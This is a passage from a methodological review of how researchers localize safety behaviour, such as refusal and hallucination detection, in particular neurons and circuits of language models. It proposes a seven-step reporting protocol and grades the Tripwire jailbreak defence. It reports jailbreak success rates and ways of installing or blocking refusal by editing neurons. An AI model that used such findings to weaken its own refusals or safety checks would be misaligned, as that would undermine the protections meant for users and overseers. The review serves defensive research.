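The connections that varied were still useful. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections common to all five conditions and added those selected for only one condition, most of which appeared in just one of that condition's three circuits. This raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 to 3 points. The added connections helped other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as the condition they were selected for. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three conditions restored almost all of the missing accuracy without the rare ones. The rare connections therefore seem to substitute for one another and for more common ones.

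The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed that six models used separate components for the two rules. In these models, the circuits for the two cues differed in both function and structure.

Each of the 75 original circuits beat 100 random circuits of the same size, so each has a p-value of about 0.01. But the random circuits were easy to beat because their connections didn't have to form a path from the input to the output.

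### When the explanations themselves disagree

Redundancy might be harmless if every valid circuit led to the same explanation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether this holds on a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Mahale ran the circuit search with 15,840 combinations of published settings, fixed in advance, and 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, including which layers were mainly responsible.

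The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, and 73 percent of pairs led to different statements. The behaviour was attributed mainly to early layers in about 48 percent of the circuits and mainly to late layers in 44 percent.

Mahale drew 1,000 collections of random circuits with the same sizes as the real ones. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27 percent of pairs for real circuits and 42 percent for random ones. Across all pairs, the random circuits' statements differed in 68 percent, and the real circuits appeared less consistent than random ones. That comparison is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so it always produces the same statement.

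The circuits also answered different prompts correctly. Pairs agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong for 60 percent of prompts, but their accuracy alone would produce nearly that much agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The result was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Mahale takes this as evidence against the idea that the search merely picks among interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

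That conclusion is too strong for circuits in general. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes averaged 51 percent, about the same as guessing between the two names. Circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour can't show whether the working ones are interchangeable. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 at larger sizes, where accuracy reached 95 percent, but when errors are rare, kappa can be low even if circuits agree on most prompts. Two circuits that each fail on an unrelated 5 percent of prompts agree on about 90 percent of prompts and have a kappa of zero. They would serve equally well for many practical purposes, although they could not both be exact descriptions of the same computation.

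Mahale also notes that the results don't show that the circuits are no better than random, that statements differ where mechanisms are the same, or that random seeds cause the problem. Mahale makes no claim about larger models, since the study covers one model and one task.

### A top neuron that was not special

Redundancy has a particular effect on probes that select few neurons. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate, meaning it will state something plausible but false. They call these hallucination neurons. The replications below find them using a probe with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the quantity that training minimizes and pushes most weights to exactly zero.

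Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe's weights on them must sum to 1. An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights, so it equals 1 whether all the weight is on one neuron or split evenly between them. If the neurons differ slightly by chance, the probe may keep one and drop the other. An L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights, so an even split lowers it from 1 to 0.5, and the probe uses both neurons.

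Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions. Between 4 and 10 of its 348,160 neurons predicted hallucinations very well on biomedical questions (AUC 0.97) but weakly on general web questions (0.63). Of the 22 neurons selected, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had left out. Lists from bootstrap resamples had an average Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.69. At most a quarter of the neurons selected with an L1 penalty also ranked at the top with an L2 penalty.

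The probes transferred better than the lists. The web and biomedical lists had no neurons in common, yet the web probe predicted hallucinations on biomedical questions with an AUC of 0.81.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons detect hallucinations and affect behaviour but are not the only location for it. The evidence for the effect on behaviour is weak. Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, but switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent, a drop more than half as large. The reported significance test compares the selected neurons with no intervention, not with random neurons.

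An independent project's website describes a separate replication in the same model that followed up the most prominent neuron. According to *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a probe with 38 neurons classified 76.5 percent of new answers correctly, and one neuron had a weight 1.65 times that of the next. *Neuron 4288* reports that this neuron failed all six tests of whether it was central. Alone it had an AUC of 0.59, while the best single neuron had 0.70. Removing it lowered the probe's accuracy by only one percentage point. It was absent when the penalty was stronger, and it fell to fifth and then eleventh place as the penalty became weaker.

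*Detection Is Not Enough* reports that with the weaker penalty, which ranked the neuron fifth, the probe used 219 neurons and its accuracy rose to 80.5 percent. The neuron's top rank was therefore an artefact of one regularization setting, although the set as a whole still predicted hallucinations. In the least convincing of the six tests, the neuron's highest correlation with any other neuron was 0.49, which is only modest evidence that it stood in for a group of similar neurons.

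The set also passed a causal test. Amplifying its 38 neurons made the model more likely to follow misleading information in a prompt, while amplifying random sets of 38 neurons had almost no effect. Safety neurons chosen by probe weight need the same two checks, one on the whole set and one on any neuron that a researcher singles out.

### Random genes that predict cancer outcomes

A set of units can be stable, predict well and still be no better than a random set. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) found this for breast cancer gene lists, called signatures, in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. Researchers had often used a signature's relation to survival as evidence that the biological process behind it drives the disease in humans.

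Venet and colleagues tested gene signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. Both were significantly associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients. They then compared 47 published cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Sixty percent of the published signatures were not significantly better than random, and 23 percent did worse than the median random set. Over 90 percent of the random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival at the 5 percent level.

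The common cause was how fast the tumour's cells were dividing. This affects survival, and it was correlated with the activity of 58 percent of the genes measured. Almost any large set of genes therefore contains some information about it. When the researchers adjusted the data for a measure of cell division, the published signatures lost most of their relation to survival.

Safety units could easily have the same problem, since *Tripwire* found that harmful and benign prompts differ on almost every neuron. Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 neurons at random, reverses the sign of those that are more active on harmless prompts, and finds that each then has a $d$ of only 0.2. If their activations have an average correlation of 0.01 within each class, their sum has a $d$ of 1.9 and scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 91 percent of the time. A detector built from selected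 neurons therefore has to do better than detectors built from random neurons, not just better than chance.

Replication would not necessarily expose the problem. In reply to the study, *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* argues that a signature with a real biological basis will predict outcomes in several independent groups of patients, while a random one that succeeds in one group will fail in others. This is true of signatures that fit the quirks of one dataset. In *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, researchers generated over 5 million random signatures, of which 1,138 were significant in all of the first three patient groups tested but none was significant in a fourth.

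The argument fails when a common cause is present in every group. In breast cancer, how strongly the published signatures were related to survival correlated at 0.97 or higher across two patient groups and two definitions of survival, even though most of the signatures were no better than random.

Some researchers had deleted known cell-division genes from their signatures, but so many other genes were correlated with cell division that the signal remained. Similarly, dropping the units that respond most strongly to prompt length would leave thousands that respond to it weakly. Matching the harmful and harmless prompts on length controls for it across all units.

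## What a localization claim should report

Researchers who want to claim that a set of units carries a safety behaviour can guard against most of the problems described so far by following seven steps. Some are established practice, at least in the more careful studies. Others are published proposals that few researchers follow yet, and the rest are inferred from the statistics rather than taken from a specific proposal.

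### A protocol in seven steps

1. State the claim and the smallest effect that would matter. Without a minimum, a large enough sample makes almost any unit significant. *Published proposal.*
2. Fix the scoring rule and $k$, and register both publicly before opening the confirmation data. A researcher who can still change them can keep trying until a result looks good. *Published proposal, which a few interpretability studies already follow.*
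3. Divide the prompts by template and source into a discovery set, a confirmation set and a set from an outside source. The confirmation set reveals effects inflated by selection, and the outside source reveals units that respond to peculiarities of the original collections. *Holding out data is established practice, but retesting individual units on both sets is an inference.*
4. Publish the scores of all units, including those the search rejected. Other researchers can then try a different $k$, or check whether units from an earlier paper outrank the rest. *Inference.*
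5. Report corrected tests, shrunken or held-out effect sizes, selection probabilities and chance-corrected overlap. A test shows whether a unit's response differs at all, but not how large the difference is or whether a new search would select the unit again. *Corrected tests are established practice, reporting overlap is a published proposal, and reporting selection probabilities for safety units is an inference.*
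6. Repeat the search in another model or a fine-tuned version. A result from one model may depend on how its developers trained it. *Published proposal.*
7. Intervene on the selected units and on layer-matched random controls. If random units change refusals just as much, the selected ones are not special. *Established in the more careful studies, although matching the controls on their importance for ordinary text is an inference.*

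Publishing all the scores takes little space. Two averages and two standard deviations for each of the million or so neurons in Qwen2.5-7B would fit in a file of about 17 megabytes.

Existing checklists cover only part of this. The one printed with *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes questions about data splits and error bars. The study reported standard errors and significance, but the answer about splits was "not applicable" because it had trained no model. Searching for safety units by mean difference doesn't involve training a model either, so a checklist like this may not lead anyone to hold out prompts.

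Eswar and colleagues ask researchers to report sufficiency, specificity, any loss in the model's other abilities, and replication in a second model. Their own results show why replication matters. Integrated gradients installed refusal better than relevance propagation in 9 of 10 comparisons on two small Llama models, but the two methods were about even on the two larger models.

### Registering the plan

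*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template for the first two steps. Before the study, researchers name the outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, such as a minimum effect size. They also disclose how many versions of the prompts they tried and which models they used during development, because quick experiments make it easy to try many designs and report only the best. Searches for safety neurons are also quick, and the one in *Tripwire* takes 79 to 92 seconds per model.

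Some interpretability studies already register their plans. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis with a status such as preregistered, exploratory or pilot, and reports a gain of 6.4 percentage points as "unclear" because the registered minimum was 8.25.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) used stricter safeguards in three studies of models trained on fluid flow. In two of them, the software would not load the test data unless the registered plan was in place and unchanged. In the last study, one of the two controls Modgil was looking for appeared in three of five new training runs. The registered minimum was four, so Modgil reported the hypothesis as only partially supported. The whole programme took about 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card.

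Preregistration is less convincing when data are this easy to generate, because a researcher could run the whole search before registering a plan. Having someone else write the confirmation prompts after registration would solve this.

### Evidence for each claim

Few papers need every step, because the four meanings of "we found the safety neurons" require different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence required | Not enough alone |
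|---|---|---|
| The unit's average activation differs between these two pools of prompts | A corrected test against a stated minimum effect, with standard errors that allow for shared templates | A place in the top $k$ |
| The unit responds to harmfulness in general | A similar effect on matched prompts and on an outside source, and a crossed design that separates harmfulness from refusal | A tiny p-value on prompts from the original sources |
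| Changing the unit changes whether the model refuses | An intervention with a larger effect than nearly all of 99 matched random controls, and little damage to other abilities | An accurate detector |
| This set of units is the place where the model computes refusal | All of the above, plus stable membership, evidence that refusal depends on the set, and evidence that other sets cannot produce the same effect | A successful intervention on the set |

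A developer who only wants a detector needs to report just its accuracy on held-out prompts, including some from an outside source. That is enough to show that the detector works, even if a new search would select completely different units.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers disclose the assumptions behind causal claims. Researchers would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal or only an association, and name the method that supports a causal claim. In the paper, they would list the assumptions, explain how to test each one or what would count against it, and discuss what would change if it failed. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patched components include every pathway that produces the behaviour. Another is that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. The high recovery that Chen and colleagues achieved by patching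 does not test either assumption.

Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on such assumptions, but their coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one. A closer check of ten papers also found none, but only one person coded them and they were not a random sample.

The requirement to rule out other sets is the hardest to meet. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that disturbing the proposed circuit should reproduce the effect and disturbing anything outside it should not. The refusal edits by Eswar and colleagues appear to fail this test, because two mostly different lists of rows each installed refusal. Each edit is good evidence for a causal claim, but together they are evidence against localizing refusal in either list. When several explanations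 fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, which here would mean publishing both lists as examples of sets that can install refusal.

### Is a Jaccard index of 0.8 a good threshold?

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They call the figure "a tentative suggestion" and say the field needs a broader discussion of how to set such thresholds. Their own circuits fall below the threshold on average, but under this proposal researchers could still publish such circuits with a caveat about their reliability.

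A fixed threshold is useful because researchers have to repeat the search to apply it, and because it stops them from calling whatever overlap they find "high". Behrouzi and colleagues report an average index of 0.768 between neuron sets found with different probe seeds and call it substantial. At a threshold of 0.8, their Llama models would pass (0.905 and 0.876), but their Qwen2.5 and Phi models (0.633 to 0.735) would not. Sets found with different harmful datasets overlapped by more than 0.9 in most models. Neither experiment resampled the prompts, so neither is the test that Méloux and colleagues have in mind. The dataset comparison also kept the probe's configuration fixed, so it may understate how much a completely new search would change the list.

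The main problem with a single threshold is that the index depends on $k$, the number of neurons the search keeps. The table shows the normal model's predictions for bootstrap lists from one pool of 200 prompts per class in Qwen2.5-7B. The rows use the same prompts and scores and differ only in $k$.

| Share of neurons selected | Mean Jaccard index | Chance-corrected index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 0.18 | 0.31 |
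| 1% | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The search would pass the 0.8 threshold only if it kept about 70 percent of all neurons. Even two random lists would pass if each contained 90 percent of them. Correcting for chance fixes the problem with random lists, but the corrected index still rises with $k$. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore favour papers that select more units, even if their scores were no more reliable.

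A better report would give the chance-corrected index for several values of $k$, alongside the value expected from sampling error alone. If the observed overlap were much lower than expected, the researcher would know to look for another cause, such as a few templates that dominate the scores. Méloux and colleagues also point out that their index counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core of important connections surrounded by minor ones that vary.

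### Grading *Tripwire*

The table compares what Zhao and colleagues did in *Tripwire* with the seven steps.

| Step | Done | Missing from the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and minimum effect | A clear practical claim, that the method stops jailbreaks at little cost | A minimum effect for each neuron |
| Scoring rule and $k$ | A full description of the filters and two fixed list sizes | Public registration |
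| Data splits | A test of the defence on attacks built from 520 AdvBench prompts | A retest of the selected neurons on new prompts, and separate prompts for training the detector |
| Scores for all units | Public code | The scores themselves |
| Uncertainty | Welch tests with a correction for multiple testing | Corrected effect sizes, selection probabilities and overlap |
| Replication | The same method in four models | A second search in any of them |
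| Intervention | Tests of refusals and general ability, and a comparison with neurons chosen by a probe | Random controls |

The evidence that the defence works is strong, and it doesn't depend on whether another search would return the same neurons. In the version that intervenes only when a detector flags a request, holding the top 2,500 neurons at their harmful averages cut average attack success from 43.0 to 1.1 percent in Llama-2-7B and from 24.1 to 2.0 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Conversation scores fell by only 5.3 and 0.5 percent, respectively.

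The evidence about the neurons is weaker, mainly because it lacks random controls. A fair control would hold random neurons from the same layers at their own average activations on harmful prompts. This control matters more than usual because almost every neuron's activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts, so the random neurons might also push the model toward refusal. The comparison with a probe can't replace this control, because neurons with large probe weights are not a random sample.

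Zhao and colleagues also argue that the defence depends on which neurons they intervene on rather than how, because it worked about equally well when they fixed the activations as the model ran and when they edited its weights. But they prove that the weight edit is mathematically identical to fixing the activations on every request, so we would expect similar results whichever neurons they had chosen.

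*Tripwire* therefore supports the claim that the two pools differ on the selected neurons, and the causal claim for the set as a whole. Without random controls, it doesn't show that these particular neurons were needed. It also provides little evidence that the neurons are where the model computes refusal, though a defence doesn't require them to be.

Much of the missing evidence would take little compute to collect. At 92 seconds per search, 100 bootstrap searches would take about two and a half hours. Random controls would take more compute, but 19 of them with 100 attack prompts each would need only 1,900 replies.

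### Continuous auditing

A protocol does little unless someone checks that researchers follow it, and peer review may not be enough. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same neural network mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because they used different methods.

Lan and colleagues propose that review continue after publication. Researchers would use a public platform to post replications, negative results and small corrections that don't justify a paper of their own, and other users could comment at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Software would also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and warn readers if one of them failed. A page about a published list of safety neurons could, for example, collect every later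 attempt to select the same neurons with new prompts. Without such a platform, a reader of the original papers may never learn that Li and colleagues retested four of the published methods with new datasets.

Lan and colleagues want interpretability to have minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge. They cite as a precedent MIAME, a standard from gene-expression research that specifies the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it. Some researchers may think interpretability is too young or changes too fast for standards, but Lan and colleagues argue that early drafts would bring disagreements into the open and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

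Getting people to take part is the harder problem. The platform has no users yet, and researchers gain little from checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope that public records of reviews and replications would help researchers' careers, but this is untested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims, but the two papers share three authors, so they are not independent signs of support in the field.

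AI systems could do some of the checking. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system for interpretability research and compares how well it and two other AI tools reproduce 16 recent papers, some of them on safety. The evaluation covers whether each reproduction kept its training and test data separate, used suitable controls and supported causal claims with real interventions. An auditor of safety neurons would mainly check the same things. But a system that reproduces experiments well may not find their flaws, and a faithful reproduction of a confounded contrast would select the same confounded units.

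### Leaving room for exploration

Strict standards could also discourage exploratory work. A researcher who notices an odd neuron has no hypothesis to register yet and may not know which effect size would matter. Requiring all seven steps before anyone could report such a neuron would keep many useful leads from other researchers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts studies that generate hypotheses from its recommendations for this reason. For studies that test hypotheses, it argues that the extra work is usually modest, because many null models need no retraining and bootstraps can reuse recorded activations.

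Researchers can publish exploratory findings if they label them as exploratory. Modgil marks every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. In one exploratory result, a direction in the model's internal state predicted a property of the fluid almost perfectly, but moving the state along that direction had no effect. This finding is useful to anyone who relies on probes, and they can see from the label that nobody has yet confirmed it on sealed data.

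*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory, intentionally or not, leads to overconfidence. The exploratory or confirmatory label therefore belongs in the abstract, where people who only want to reuse a list of neurons will see it. An unconfirmed list does little harm as a lead for further work, but it becomes a problem when developers freeze those neurons to protect a model, or when other researchers study only the listed neurons, as geneticists did with the variant 5-HTTLPR.
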